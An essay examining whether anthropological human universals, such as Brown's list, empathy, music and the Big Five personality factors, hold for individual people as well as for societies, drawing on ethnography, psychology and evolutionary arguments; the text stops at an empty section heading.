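# Whether cross-cultural human universals hold for individual people

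## What a human universal is and where the lists come from

A human universal is a feature of culture, society, language, behavior or mind found among every people in the ethnographic and historical record. Anthropologists have proposed hundreds. Some are customs, such as marriage and body adornment, and others are traits of mind, such as fear or the ability to recognize faces. Researchers value them mostly as evidence about human nature, because a trait shared by peoples who had little or no contact with one another probably has a cause they also share.

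Empathy is a standard example of a human universal. Donald E. Brown, the anthropologist who compiled the best-known list, includes it among the universals of mind in *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (2004), together with wariness around snakes. The claim is that every known people shows empathy. Every person may well have it too, but that is a different claim. A society-level universal is a feature that every known society has, whether or not every member has it. A person-level universal is a feature that every person, or every person of a stated sex or age, has in every society. Brown points out that music and dance exist in all societies although plenty of individuals neither dance nor make music. With empathy it is harder to tell which claim the evidence supports, and the answer depends partly on how anthropologists compiled the list.

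The same question comes up in value learning, which means building an AI system that infers what people value from evidence about them, instead of having its designers write the values in. The evidence usually comes from many people, so the system primarily learns about a population, and what it learns may not hold for the person using it.

### How the lists were made

The idea behind the lists is older than any of them. Nineteenth-century anthropologists held to the "psychic unity of mankind", the postulate that all human beings, whatever their culture or race, share the same basic mental make-up. According to AnthroBase's *Postulate of the psychic unity of mankind*, an entry in an online dictionary of anthropology, Adolf Bastian formulated it in Germany and passed it to his student Franz Boas, who took it to America, while Edward B. Tylor introduced it in Britain. For Tylor it was more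 a working assumption than a finding. Tylor, in *The Science of Culture*, the first chapter of his *Primitive Culture* (1871), thought it "possible and desirable" to treat mankind as homogeneous in nature, so that he could set one people's tools and myths beside another's without stopping over race. (He still ranked the societies themselves by grade of civilization.)

Lists followed in the first half of the twentieth century. Clark Wissler wrote of a "universal cultural pattern" in the 1920s, Bronislaw Malinowski listed universal types of institution in the early 1940s, and George P. Murdock published "The Common Denominator of Cultures" in 1945. *66 universals of culture* reprints Murdock's list from E. O. Wilson's book *Consilience*. The list includes food taboos, funeral rites, joking, inheritance rules, surgery and attempts to control the weather. Nearly all the entries are customs or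 institutions, so they describe societies rather than each person in them. Someone can spend their whole life in a society with inheritance rules and surgery without inheriting anything or performing surgery.

By the 1960s the project had powerful critics, including Geertz. *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man* retold the history from Wissler to Murdock in order to attack it. Geertz's main argument was that if a word like "religion" has definite content, then Aztec human sacrifice and Zuni rain dances are not the same thing, and the claim of universality is false. If the word is general enough to cover both, the claim is true but tells us next to nothing. He called such entries "fake universals", a term he borrowed from an older anthropologist, A. L. Kroeber. This dilemma is a real problem for religion, marriage or property, but much less of one for childhood fear of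 strangers, which has definite content that a visitor could look for anywhere. Geertz's other complaint applies even to entries like that. He argued that both the Enlightenment philosophers and the list-makers were after a general type, Man with a capital M, and so treated the differences among actual individuals as secondary.

Brown recalls in *Human Universals (1991)*, his later reflections on his book of that name, that American anthropologists spent much of the twentieth century denying universals or playing them down. Some of the field's most famous studies set out to refute a universal, but in the early 1980s other fieldworkers refuted several of their claims. Deborah Gewertz overturned Margaret Mead's claim that women were dominant among the Tchambuli of New Guinea, Ekkehart Malotki overturned Benjamin Lee Whorf's claim that the Hopi had no sense of time, and Derek Freeman overturned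 Mead's claim that Samoan teenagers were free of adolescent stress. Freeman's book set off a long and bitter quarrel. His later charge that Mead's informants had hoaxed her did not hold up, but Brown thinks Freeman's original criticism still stands.

Brown had started out on the relativist side. In his own account, which Human Journey quotes, he was teaching a seminar with his colleague Donald Symons when Symons listed sex differences that he took to hold in all cultures. Brown bet him that he could find a society on record in which every one of them was reversed. He lost, which helped push him into writing the book. So much was coming out on universals by then that he nearly dropped the plan. He returned to it when he thought of a chapter that would present the whole list of universals as an imaginary ethnography of a single tribe, the "Universal People".

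Here are some of the things the Universal People have, sorted by Brown's own headings:

| Realm | Examples |
|---|---|
| Culture | myths, body adornment, a concept of luck |
| Language | grammar, antonyms, words with several meanings |
| Social life | division of labor, kinship systems, reciprocity |
| Behavior | gossip, gestures, aggression |
| Mind | empathy, wariness around snakes, psychological defense mechanisms |

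Most of the list's readers were outside anthropology, especially after the psychologist Steven Pinker printed it as an appendix to *The Blank Slate* in 2002. Cultural anthropologists, who were best placed to check it, were the least persuaded that it mattered. Brown has accepted one criticism of its contents and would now reconsider the entry for the Oedipus complex, Freud's theory of a child's rivalry with one parent for the other. The entry is still in Pinker's reprint.

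### What the lists rest on

Most of the entries come from ethnographies, written accounts of a people by an observer who has usually lived among them. The headnote in *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals*, the version that Pinker printed, describes the entries as mainly "surface" universals of behavior and overt language, and says the list omits the deeper mental structures that only theory and experiment reveal. About forty items were added after 1989, and many of those are more psychological, such as pride, shame, hope, and a concept of fairness.

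To test a claim of universality, a researcher has to compare many such accounts, and the choice of societies matters a great deal because neighbors borrow customs from one another and related peoples inherit the same ones. Ten similar societies may therefore amount to a single independent case, which anthropologists call Galton's problem. Murdock and White (1969), in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, offered the most widely known remedy. Murdock had grouped more than 1,250 societies into 200 "provinces" of similar culture, and the two generally took one well-described society from each. They dropped two provinces because nobody could tie the evidence to a particular place and date, dropped fourteen because they were too similar to another, and split two others in half. That left 186 societies, including the Romans of the early empire and the Babylonians at the end of Hammurabi's reign.

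Murdock and White also tied each society to one local community at one date, typically the place where the main ethnographer had done the most intensive fieldwork. This stops a researcher from combining a marriage rule from one century with an inheritance rule from another, but it means that one community has to represent the Japanese and another the Russians. In *Subsistence Economy and Supportive Practices*, Murdock and Morrow (1970) warned users of their codes for the sample that what holds for the chosen community may not hold for the larger society. The data are also old, with about 89 percent of the data points in the current digital edition, Murdock and White (2025), *D-PLACE dataset derived from Murdock and White 1969 'Standard Cross-Cultural Sample'*, describing life in 1950 or earlier.

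The unit of study throughout is the society. Suppose an ethnographer sees villagers comfort a hurt child and weep with a widow, and writes that these people feel deeply for one another. A coder later turns that sentence into one entry in a table with 186 rows, one for each society. Nobody checks how many villagers were unmoved. Ethnographers do sometimes count individuals, but for most traits on the list the only evidence is a general report like this one. Tylor defended the practice in 1871. He thought societies were so regular that the student of culture could "drop individual differences out of sight", much as a person looking down from a hill sees regiments and forgets the soldiers, though he also warned that some philosophers miss the particulars by looking only at the whole. This is a reasonable way to trace the history of customs, which was Tylor's purpose, but it leaves very little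 in the record about variance, the usual measure of how much people differ, calculated as the average squared distance of individual scores from their mean.

Even as claims about societies, the entries vary in quality. Brown concedes that no one can know what is true of all societies, so every claim of universality rests on a sample, and most of the sampling was not rigorous. Different observers wrote the original descriptions, sometimes generations apart, and often described a trait too loosely for anyone to be sure that two of them had seen the same thing. Brown still thinks that evidence from only two societies can be highly suggestive if they are different enough. His example is film that Australian prospectors shot in the 1930s when they entered a high New Guinea valley no outsider had reached before. The prospectors and the valley's people had a lot in common that neither could have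 borrowed from the other. Brown also suspects that anthropologists missed many universals because they looked so much harder for differences.

Still, one well-studied people can be enough to change an entry. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) reports that the Northern Aché of Paraguay seem to have lost lullabies, along with other complex cultural traits, after their population shrank sharply several times. The title of its source, a 2025 paper by Singh and Hill, also mentions the loss of dance, and dance is on Brown's list. If that finding stands, dance becomes a near universal, a feature with few known exceptions among societies. According to OECS, the psychological mechanisms behind lullabies are still universal, so a whole people can lack the custom while its members keep the capacity for it.

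Psychologists test people one at a time, so they seem able to supply what ethnographers leave out, but most of their subjects have come from Western countries. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009), in *The Weirdest People in the World*, cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 68 percent of subjects came from the United States and 96 percent from Western industrialized countries, which have about 12 percent of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67 percent of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues call such people WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and argue that they are often outliers even on basic tasks. One example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. American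 undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion.

Henrich and colleagues expect that a full accounting would turn up many universals, and they cite Brown's book in support. But they leave society-level universals such as dancing, cooking and kinship out of their review for two reasons. Systematic measurements of individuals are typically missing for these traits, and surface descriptions of such customs imply nothing specific about anyone's psychology. So for much of Brown's list, the evidence covers many societies but includes little data on individuals, while psychology has had plenty of data on individuals from a small part of the world.

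### Why a trait might be universal

Without measurements of individuals, the cause of a universal is the next best guide to what it implies about a person. Brown thinks three causes account for most, if not all, universals: the spread of ancient and useful inventions, the reflection of physical facts in culture, and the workings of the human mind.

Some universals, such as cooking, toolmaking and the use of fire, seem to have been practiced by the earliest human populations, who carried them wherever they went. A practice can survive this way as long as enough people keep it up and teach it, so a person who never cooks is not an exception to the universal. Cooking does require a mind that can learn to cook, but that ability doesn't explain why cooking is universal, since people can also learn chess, which is not.

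The second cause is that different peoples noticed the same thing. Every language has kin terms that substantially match the relationships created by sexual reproduction, because those relationships exist everywhere. In a surprising number of unrelated languages, the word for the pupil of the eye means a little person, apparently because people see themselves reflected there. These universals reflect facts about the body and show very little about anyone's motives or feelings. Brown gives the example of cultures that prefer one hand for greetings and oaths. They prefer the right hand, probably because most people in every society are right-handed. All of those societies also include left-handers, so a right-handed majority was enough to produce the custom.

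Only the third cause directly concerns what is inside each person. If people in every society comfort those who are hurt because human minds respond to another's pain, then empathy is a feature of human minds, including your neighbor's. But it is often hard to tell whether a given universal has this cause. Nobody disputes that dogs are widespread because people passed them on, but OECS notes that researchers still struggle to separate biology from cultural transmission in music.

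Even a universal that has its cause in the mind may not hold for every individual. Brown reasons that whatever is constant through all societies must come from something that goes with people wherever they go. That seems right, but a trait can be present in every group without being present in every member. If nine out of ten adults in every village felt strong empathy, every village would look empathic to a visitor, and empathy would be on the list. Brown also does not hold that human nature is identical in everyone. He writes that genes build minds in interaction with environments that vary, and that the results differ "in varying degrees from one individual to another".

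## Kinds of universal and what each implies about one person

"Every society has members who dance" is a much weaker claim than "every person dances", because one dancer per society is enough to make it true. If each of Murdock's roughly 1,250 societies had a thousand members, dance would be a society-level universal even if only one person in each society danced, or about 1,250 people out of 1.25 million. The inference does work in the other direction, since a society where everyone dances has members who dance.

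A little algebra makes the gap clear. Number the world's societies from 1 to n. Let p₁ be the fraction of people in society 1 who have some trait, and w₁ that society's share of the world's population, and so on for the rest. The chance that a randomly chosen person has the trait is then

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If we know only that every society has some members with a trait, the chance that a randomly chosen person has it could be anywhere from nearly zero to 100%. A person-level universal is a trait that every member of every society has. For an institution such as inheritance, the share of people who have it has no clear meaning, because a person can know or follow its rules, but only a society can have the institution.

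Brown distinguished universals like music and dance, which "have a collective rather than individual referent", from those found in all normal individuals, or in all those of one sex or age. For example, everyone past infancy gestures, sorts things into kinds and uses notions like "not" and "or", and children everywhere pick up language with a skill that adults lack. These claims are about individual people. But Brown's examples also include that women everywhere do most of the child care and are, on average, younger than their mates. Neither has to be true of a particular woman, since many women have no children or are older than their husbands. Brown loses track of his own distinction within a paragraph, so readers of a bare list are likely to miss it too.

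### Brown's formal types

In his 1991 book, Brown adapted a scheme that linguists had used to classify the universals of language. Linguists compare whole languages, so the adapted scheme classifies universals by how many societies have a trait and under what conditions, but not by how many people have it.

| Type | Definition | Example | What follows about a randomly chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|
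| Absolute universal | Every known people has it | Gossip | Gossip goes on around them. They may or may not take part. |
| Near universal | A few peoples lack it, or may lack it | Making fire, keeping dogs | Their society very probably has it. |
| Conditional universal | Wherever a condition holds, the trait comes with it | Calluses after sustained friction | They have the trait if the condition holds for them and the rule is about persons. |
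| Statistical universal | Unrelated societies have it well above the rate of chance | A word for the eye's pupil that means a little person | Almost nothing. Even their society may lack it. |
| Universal pool | Every society draws on the same limited set of options | Speech sounds, the distinctions behind kin terms | Their version comes from the set, but it could be any of the options. |

An absolute universal, which occurs in every population, can be less likely to hold for a given person than a near universal, which has a few exceptions. Homicide is an absolute universal and dog-keeping only a near universal, but far more people have kept a dog than have killed anyone. The peoples without dogs are few and small, so they barely change the probability that a randomly chosen person has kept one.

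Conditional universals are the best of these for predicting what a person will be like, provided that the rule applies to individuals. For example, anyone's palm will form calluses if it is rubbed for long enough, so a clerk with smooth hands is no exception. The rule that if a culture prefers one hand, it prefers the right is also conditional, but it applies to cultures, so a left-handed person doesn't break it.

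Some universal psychological mechanisms may, like the one that forms calluses, produce different results in different conditions. Brown describes tentative evidence that people average the faces they see and judge beauty from that average. This mechanism would produce different standards of beauty in different places, and also in two neighbors who grew up among different faces. OECS gives the example of jealousy, whose severity varies a good deal between societies, apparently in part because parental investment and men's certainty of being the father also vary. Because that evidence compares societies, it doesn't show whether a given man becomes more jealous when his own circumstances change.

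### Konner's list

In *The Evolution of Childhood* (2010), the anthropologist Melvin Konner separates five meanings of "universal" according to who has the trait. Moynihan (2016) reprints the passage in *LSC Family and Diversity Issues Supplement*.

| Meaning of "universal" | Example | What follows about a randomly chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| All normal members of every society do it | Walking on two legs, smiling in greeting | They do it, if they are normal in the relevant way. |
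| All normal members of an age or sex class do it | The Moro reflex, in which a startled newborn flings out its arms | They do it if they belong to the class. |
| A statistical regularity holds in every population | Men are more physically aggressive than women on average | Their odds shift, sometimes only slightly. |
| Every culture has it | Rules against incest and homicide | They live under such a rule. They may break it. |
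| Some members of every population have it, often very few | Homicide, major depression, suicide | They probably don't have it. |

(Konner's "statistical regularities" are different from Brown's "statistical universals". Konner's hold in every population, while Brown's only have to turn up more often than chance.)

Some universals are things most people never do. Homicide is a human universal, but the next person you meet has probably never killed anyone. Konner also counts both incest and the taboo against it as universals, which is consistent because the first claim is about what a few people do and the second is about what cultures forbid. So you can't infer from the label "universal" alone whether a person is likely to want something, shun it, or have never thought about it.

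Regularities in averages are easier to overrate. *Personality traits across countries* cites a finding that across 56 cultures, women on average rate themselves higher than men in agreeableness and in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset. Suppose the gap on such a trait were 0.4 standard deviations in every society. (The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are.) If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no gap. A difference in averages can therefore hold in every society and still not hold for many pairs of individuals.

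### Norenzayan and Heine's levels

Psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine (2005) set out another classification in *Psychological Universals*, based on how much of a psychological process is the same across cultures.

An existential universal is a capacity that exists everywhere, though people may use it in different ways. In Heine's experiments on persistence, both Japanese and North American students could draw motivation from how they had done on a task. But the Japanese students worked longer at a similar task after failing, while the North American students worked longer after succeeding.

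A functional universal also serves the same purpose everywhere. In experimental games, people in very different societies have given up their own money to punish a player who shared too little. Punishment served the same purpose in these societies, but people in some punished far more readily than people in others.

An accessibility universal, the most demanding level, is a capacity that people everywhere use to the same degree. A common candidate is social facilitation, in which an audience makes people faster at easy, well-practiced tasks.

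Researchers place a trait at one of these levels by comparing cultures, usually by their averages. Suppose an audience speeds people up by 10 percent on average in each of two towns. Social facilitation then passes the strictest test. But the averages would be the same if, in both towns, a third of the people sped up by 30 percent and the rest didn't change. Norenzayan and Heine's levels improve on a list that only records whether a trait is present, and they stop researchers from treating "everyone can" as "everyone does equally", but they don't limit how much two people in the same town can differ.

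### Music

Music is a good test because researchers have studied it both in whole peoples and in individuals. The most serious exception among peoples is the Northern Aché, who seem to have lost both lullabies and dance. The anthropologist Kim Hill lived with them for 122 months between 1977 and 2020. Hill found no evidence of lullabies or dance during that time, according to the abstract of Singh and Hill's 2025 paper, which accompanies Neuroscience News' *Dance and Lullabies May Not Be Human Universals After All*.

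The Northern Aché do sing. ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) describes men singing alone, mainly about hunting, and women singing about dead loved ones. Parents also need to calm fussy babies, but they use playful speech, funny faces and giggling instead of lullabies. Singh and Hill think population declines caused the Northern Aché to lose lullabies, along with shamanism, horticulture and the ability to make fire. They kept fire going by carrying burning sticks, so they are also one of the exceptions to universal fire-making. They might instead have lost dance and lullabies more recently, since their puberty ceremonies and hunting magic disappeared after they settled on reservations.

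If a Northern Aché man has never danced, that probably doesn't mean he couldn't. The Southern Aché dance together and play flutes, and the Northern Aché took up church singing when missionaries brought it. Singh and Hill rightly claim only that their observations are consistent with a universal capacity for dance and infant-directed song. Not dancing is poor evidence that a person can't dance if nobody around them ever has. For the same reason, we can't infer much about each member's capacity from the fact that a society is full of dancers.

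That second point applies to a recent argument about the age of music. Human populations first split about 135,000 years ago, when the ancestors of today's Khoisan peoples of southern Africa diverged from the rest. *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* argues that musicality is at least that old, because if it had appeared later, some living populations should lack it, and researchers know of none that do. The paper counts synchronized group dance among the building blocks that music shares across cultures, but the Northern Aché don't practice it, so the argument has to be about capacity rather than practice. Even then, its conclusion is about populations, not every person in them. A trait can persist in every population even though most people lack it, as left-handedness has.

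Some people are clear exceptions to the idea that everyone enjoys music. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes a man, BW, who took the Barcelona Music Reward Questionnaire, a standard measure of the pleasure people get from music. He scored −9 on a scale where the comparison group averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 10. On a second questionnaire, about physical pleasures, he chose the answer indicating no pleasure for 91 percent of the items about sound but only 22 percent of the others, close to the comparison group's 17 percent. So he enjoys most other physical pleasures about as much as other people do, but his indifference covers sound in general, which is broader than the name "musical anhedonia" suggests.

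It is harder to say how many people are like this. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged in people with musical anhedonia* gives the usual definition, which is blunted pleasure in music that is not better explained by poor perception, depression or a general loss of pleasure. Researchers have found candidates by taking the bottom 10 percent of scores on the questionnaire, which meant scores of 65 or lower. They chose that 10 percent cut-off, so it is not an estimate of prevalence, and the same score may select a different share of another group. *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues, 2025) reports questionnaire scores for 9,169 Swedish twins, which ranged from 20 to 100 with a mean of 71 and a standard deviation of 14. A rough calculation from those figures puts about three in ten of the twins at or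 below 65. Most of those people presumably like music, but less than others do.

The twins also offer evidence on why people differ. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so identical twins should be more alike in a trait that genes affect. In the Swedish sample, scores correlated at 0.55 between identical twins and 0.24 between fraternal twins. From this, Bignardi and colleagues estimated that 54 percent of the variation in scores in the population was associated with genetic differences, a fraction called heritability. Experiences the twins did not share and measurement error accounted for the rest. About 70 percent of the genetic influence was independent of how well people perceive music and how strongly they respond to rewards in general.

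The participants were middle-aged Swedes, and heritability doesn't explain why humans enjoy music at all. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that genes give everyone the same love of music and upbringing creates all the differences. Enjoyment of music also has several parts. Genetic influences on, for example, emotional response to music and pleasure in moving to it were partly distinct, and people with musical anhedonia still feel a pleasurable urge to move to a beat. So "everyone has a capacity for music" could be true of one part and false of another in the same person.

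### The Big Five

The Big Five personality traits are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Psychologists identified them with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questionnaire items whose answers rise and fall together across people. For instance, people who call themselves talkative also tend to say they like parties, and extraversion is the name for what such items have in common.

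A universal of this kind requires people to differ. If everyone were equally talkative and equally fond of parties, the answers couldn't correlate, and there would be no factor to find. Even if the same five factors turned up in every society, a randomly chosen person could still score anywhere on each of them. The Big Five are a claim about shared structure, meaning the set of components people have in common and the relations among them. A person's own scores are individual weights, meaning how strongly that person holds each component, and they can't be inferred from evidence for the structure.

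Gordon Allport, a founder of personality psychology, had a more radical objection. According to *If Gordon Allport was right*, he thought that the common traits found by factor analysis describe only an abstract average person, not individuals. That seems too strong, since an extraversion score does place someone relative to other people. But Allport was right that five factors found by comparing people need not be five parts of anyone's mind.

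The structure may not be universal either. In 2013, Michael Gurven and colleagues reported that they could not find the five factors among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. The only two factors they found were pro-sociality, which resembles agreeableness, and industriousness, which resembles conscientiousness. *Personality traits across countries* also mentions studies elsewhere that could replicate only three of the five.

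One explanation is that the questionnaires failed. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites evidence that Big Five questionnaires work less well outside WEIRD countries, especially in face-to-face interviews, and the Tsimane farmers were illiterate. In a study of 19 countries, the five-factor structure held up reasonably well everywhere, but a short questionnaire was more reliable where educational achievement was higher. Individual items can also fail. Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023), in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, recall that very few people in the Philippines endorsed an item about enjoying roller coasters, which are rare there. They work from the theory that traits are inner dispositions that culture cannot change, although it shapes the habits that express them. On that theory, the Tsimane could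 have the five dispositions but express them through habits that a translated questionnaire doesn't capture.

Another explanation is that the number of factors really varies. *Unusual Configurations of Personality Traits Indicate Multiple Patterns of Their Coalescence* raises the possibility that all five factors emerge only in sufficiently complex societies. In a 2022 study of 115 nations, cited by OECS, Durkee and colleagues found that "niche diversity", roughly the variety of social and economic roles open to people, predicts personality structure. Where nearly everyone has to farm, hunt and raise children, traits that vary independently in a city may remain correlated.

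The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Confusion alone is unlikely to have produced two factors that make sense, but a wish to look good to the interviewer might have. The Big Five could still be an absolute universal if the questionnaires failed. If roles matter, the Big Five are a conditional universal, with five factors appearing only where life is varied enough. Either way, a Big Five score may describe a Tsimane farmer badly, even in comparison with the neighbors, because its items don't correlate well with one another among the Tsimane.

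### "Normal" adults

Claims about every person usually come with a qualification. Brown writes of "(normal)" individuals, Konner of "normal" members of a society, and OECS of "typically developing" humans. Other writers exclude people with brain damage. Some qualification of this kind is unavoidable, since hardly any ability is present in every living person, including those in comas.

A clause that excludes some people from a universal is a principled limit when one can identify those people without looking at the trait. If a newborn shows no Moro reflex, a doctor looks for an injured nerve or other damage, and can often confirm it without relying on the reflex. The claim that all newborns with an intact nervous system have the reflex could therefore turn out to be false.

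A claim about all normal people becomes circular when it excludes someone only for lacking the trait. BW is an exception to "all normal people enjoy music", though most of his other pleasures are ordinary. The definition of musical anhedonia already rules out poor perception, depression and general loss of pleasure, so the people who meet it are normal in most of the ways that could excuse an exception. Anyone who still calls them abnormal must be counting their indifference to music as the abnormality, which makes the claim impossible to disprove. Finding a difference in their brains doesn't help much, because a difference isn't necessarily damage, and presumably every lasting psychological difference between two people has some basis in the brain, including a taste for jazz over opera.

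Two universals on Konner's list fit together awkwardly. The claim that smiling in greeting is universal covers only normal people, so a person with severe depression who doesn't smile is not an exception to it. That same person is evidence for the other universal, that major depression occurs in every population.

The best defense of the clause is an analogy with anatomy. An anatomy textbook describes the human heart as having four chambers. Some babies are born with fewer working chambers, but this doesn't refute the textbook, because it describes a typical design that development sometimes fails to produce. On this view, universals of mind also describe a typical design. Brown holds that the observed variation in behavior is "entirely compatible with a panhuman design of the mind", allowing for sex and age. There are also evolutionary reasons to expect such a design.

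This is a good defense of the textbook sentence, but it works for the heart partly because physiologists know what the heart is for and can tell when one is failing, whatever its shape. Psychologists often lack that knowledge. Nobody has established what enjoying music is for, or whether it is for anything, so there is no separate test of whether BW's mind is failing at it. Malformed hearts are also rare and usually distinct from healthy ones, while scores for musical pleasure run continuously from very low to very high, and inherited differences contribute to the spread. There may be no single level of musical pleasure that counts as the design. Empathy raises the same difficulty with more at stake, because people with psychopathy have little concern for others and may seem normal in many other respects.

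Even where the defense succeeds, it turns a claim about individual people into a claim about the species. "The human heart has four chambers" supports a confident guess about a stranger only because we also know that malformed hearts are rare. To make a similar guess about a psychological trait, we need to know who the clause excludes and how many of them there are. If "normal" meant not being in the lowest tenth for musical pleasure, "all normal people score above the cut-off" would be true in any population, but assuming that a stranger scores above it would still be wrong one time in ten.

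## The argument that evolution gives everyone the same mental design

*On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) makes the fullest evolutionary case for a mental design common to all people. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides helped found evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind as products of natural selection. They wanted to explain how people could share a single human nature even though genes help build minds and geneticists had shown that everyone except identical twins has a unique combination of genes.

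In this argument, innate psychology consists of the mechanisms that evolution produced and the programs that make them develop, while manifest psychology is what people think, feel and do. Only innate psychology is supposed to be universal, since one mechanism can produce different behavior in two people with different experiences. This is still a claim about individuals, because every normal person of a given sex and age should have the mechanism.

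The idea shaped evolutionary psychology, and writers on AI alignment later borrowed it. In *The theoretical foundations of evolutionary psychology*, Tooby and Cosmides (2015) still named mapping "our universal human nature" as the field's first long-term goal. Arslan and Penke, in *Evolutionary genetics*, mention a less principled reason for the emphasis on universals. They note that the field began close to experimental cognitive psychology, where researchers tend to treat individual differences as statistical noise.

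### From many genes to one design

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped the ancestors who had it, or their relatives, to reproduce. A complex adaptation, such as the eye, has many parts that depend on one another. Tooby and Cosmides expect much of the mind to consist of complex adaptations. Early AI research had shown that even moving a few blocks around takes a lot of machinery, and our ancestors had to solve harder problems, such as finding mates, avoiding poisons and spotting unreliable partners.

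Complex adaptations need many genes, often hundreds or thousands, and the parts those genes build have to fit together, like the parts of a car. A car runs just as well with a radiator hose of another color, and slightly worse with a slightly worse part. But radically redesigning one part of the engine without changing the others stops the engine.

Sexual reproduction makes it hard to pass on a set of genes that work together, because each parent gives a child only a random half of their genes. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, but Tooby and Cosmides knew of no case in humans where even 20 genes with interacting functions had stayed linked. If two parents had very different designs for the same mental mechanism, their child would get part of each set of instructions and probably couldn't build either design.

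The paper doesn't give numbers for this, but we can calculate an example. Suppose a mechanism needs 50 genes, 90 percent of people have a working version of each, and having one working gene makes a person no more likely to have another. The share of people with the full set is then 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5 percent. The table gives the result for other frequencies, and for a mechanism that needs 1,000 genes.

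| Share of people with a working version of each gene | Share with all 50 | Share with all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | practically nobody |
| 99% | about 60% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | about 95% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 90% |

So if nearly everyone has a mechanism that needs many genes, nearly everyone must have a working version of each of those genes. (People carry two copies of most genes, which changes the numbers but not the lesson. Say the working version makes up 90 percent of all copies. If one working copy is enough, 99 percent of people have it, and about 60 percent have the full set of 50. If both copies have to work, only about one person in 38,000 has the full set.)

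The same reasoning applies while the mechanism is evolving. If a new gene is useful only alongside ten others, and half the population has each of those ten, only one carrier in 1,024 benefits from it. Selection can hardly favor a gene that helps so rarely. New parts spread mainly when they improve a design that almost everyone already has, so complex designs grow by small additions to a common base.

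Tooby and Cosmides think people vary genetically mainly because of disease. A parasite species can go through nearly a million generations in one host's lifetime, which gives it time to adapt to that host's proteins. If the host's children have different proteins, the parasite has to adapt again. The paper compares people to three houses with the same layout, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites from the wooden house can't eat the brick one. On this theory, most genetic variation is in the materials bodies are built from, and inherited differences in personality are largely a side effect. The argument for a common design doesn't depend on this theory, which only explains why so much variation exists alongside that design.

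### What can still vary

The calculation covers only genes whose other versions would break the mechanism. Suppose instead that 50 genes each come in two working versions, one that raises the threshold at which a person gets angry by one point and one that has no effect. Everyone would still have a complete anger mechanism, but their thresholds would differ. If everyone has an even chance of getting either version of each gene, about 97 percent of people would have between 18 and 32 threshold-raising versions. Recombination would do no damage, because any mixture of versions gives a working mechanism.

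Tooby and Cosmides expect a great deal of this kind of variation. They expect people's tastes, talents, activity levels and thresholds to differ, just as no two stomachs have quite the same size or shape. Some people would inherit a "shorter fuse" than others but have the same mechanism for aggression. Tooby and Cosmides compare the effect of this genetic noise to 10,000 microscopic lesions placed at random in brains that started out identical.

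Someone with a high threshold for activating a mechanism can look just like someone who lacks it. In one of their examples, everyone has a mechanism for acquiring a fear of snakes, but thresholds differ, so two people can watch a companion recoil from a snake and only one of them develop a phobia. In another, someone who has never had reason to suspect a partner may never have felt sexual jealousy, despite having the mechanism for it. In both cases, an observer would say that some people have the trait and others lack it. Norenzayan and Heine would call the underlying capacity an existential universal.

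Circumstances can also change the settings of a shared mechanism. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that a man who thinks his wife could find a better partner may become jealous on less evidence, and that violent treatment in childhood may lower the threshold for aggression because such treatment once reliably predicted a violent environment later in life. These are hypotheses, and the paper offers much less evidence for them than for the general point that a shared mechanism can produce lasting differences between people.

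### Switches and alternative types

The biologist David Sloan Wilson objected in 1994 that, if the argument were sound, no sexually reproducing species could have alternative designs that are inherited, yet many do. Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology*, retells the case of *P. sculpta*, a small marine crustacean whose males come in three sizes. Large males guard harems inside sponges, small males sneak past them, and medium males get in by looking like females and imitating female courtship. All three types have equal reproductive success, and genetic differences determine which type a male becomes.

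This shows that one species can have more than one design, but Tooby and Cosmides's 1990 paper already allowed for that. It described genetic switches, in which a single gene selects between two large programs that everybody carries. Sex is the obvious human example. The paper identified the switch as the gene for a protein called the H-Y antigen, but biologists now identify it as SRY, another gene on the Y chromosome. Recombination can't break up a single-gene switch, and both programs survive because everyone carries the genes for them.

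The concession weakens Tooby and Cosmides's argument more than they admit. A man carries almost all the genes for building a uterus but doesn't have one. So the arithmetic shows at most that everyone carries the same genetic instructions, and a genetic switch can still give two people different mechanisms. Tooby and Cosmides expect such switches to be rare in personality, because a switch fixes a person's strategy at conception, before anything can be known about the world the child will face. An environmental cue would usually work better, as when incubation temperature determines an alligator's sex. That is a reasonable guess about what selection would favor, but the arithmetic doesn't imply it. Wilson thought that single genes could cause many other differences in human adaptations, and some researchers have proposed that psychopathy is an evolved type.

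Selection can also maintain several types in the same population. If birds learn to look for the most common color of moth, moths of the rarer color survive better until they become common themselves, so both colors persist. Extraverts and introverts might coexist in a similar way. To show that they do, Tooby and Cosmides would want evidence that each type is a strategy with many coordinated parts, that the parts fit together in a way that makes adaptive sense, and that each type does worse as it becomes more common. They knew of no personality trait that met all three requirements. These are good tests for a complex strategy, but selection can also maintain variation in a single threshold, which needs no coordinated parts.

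### Why inherited differences persist

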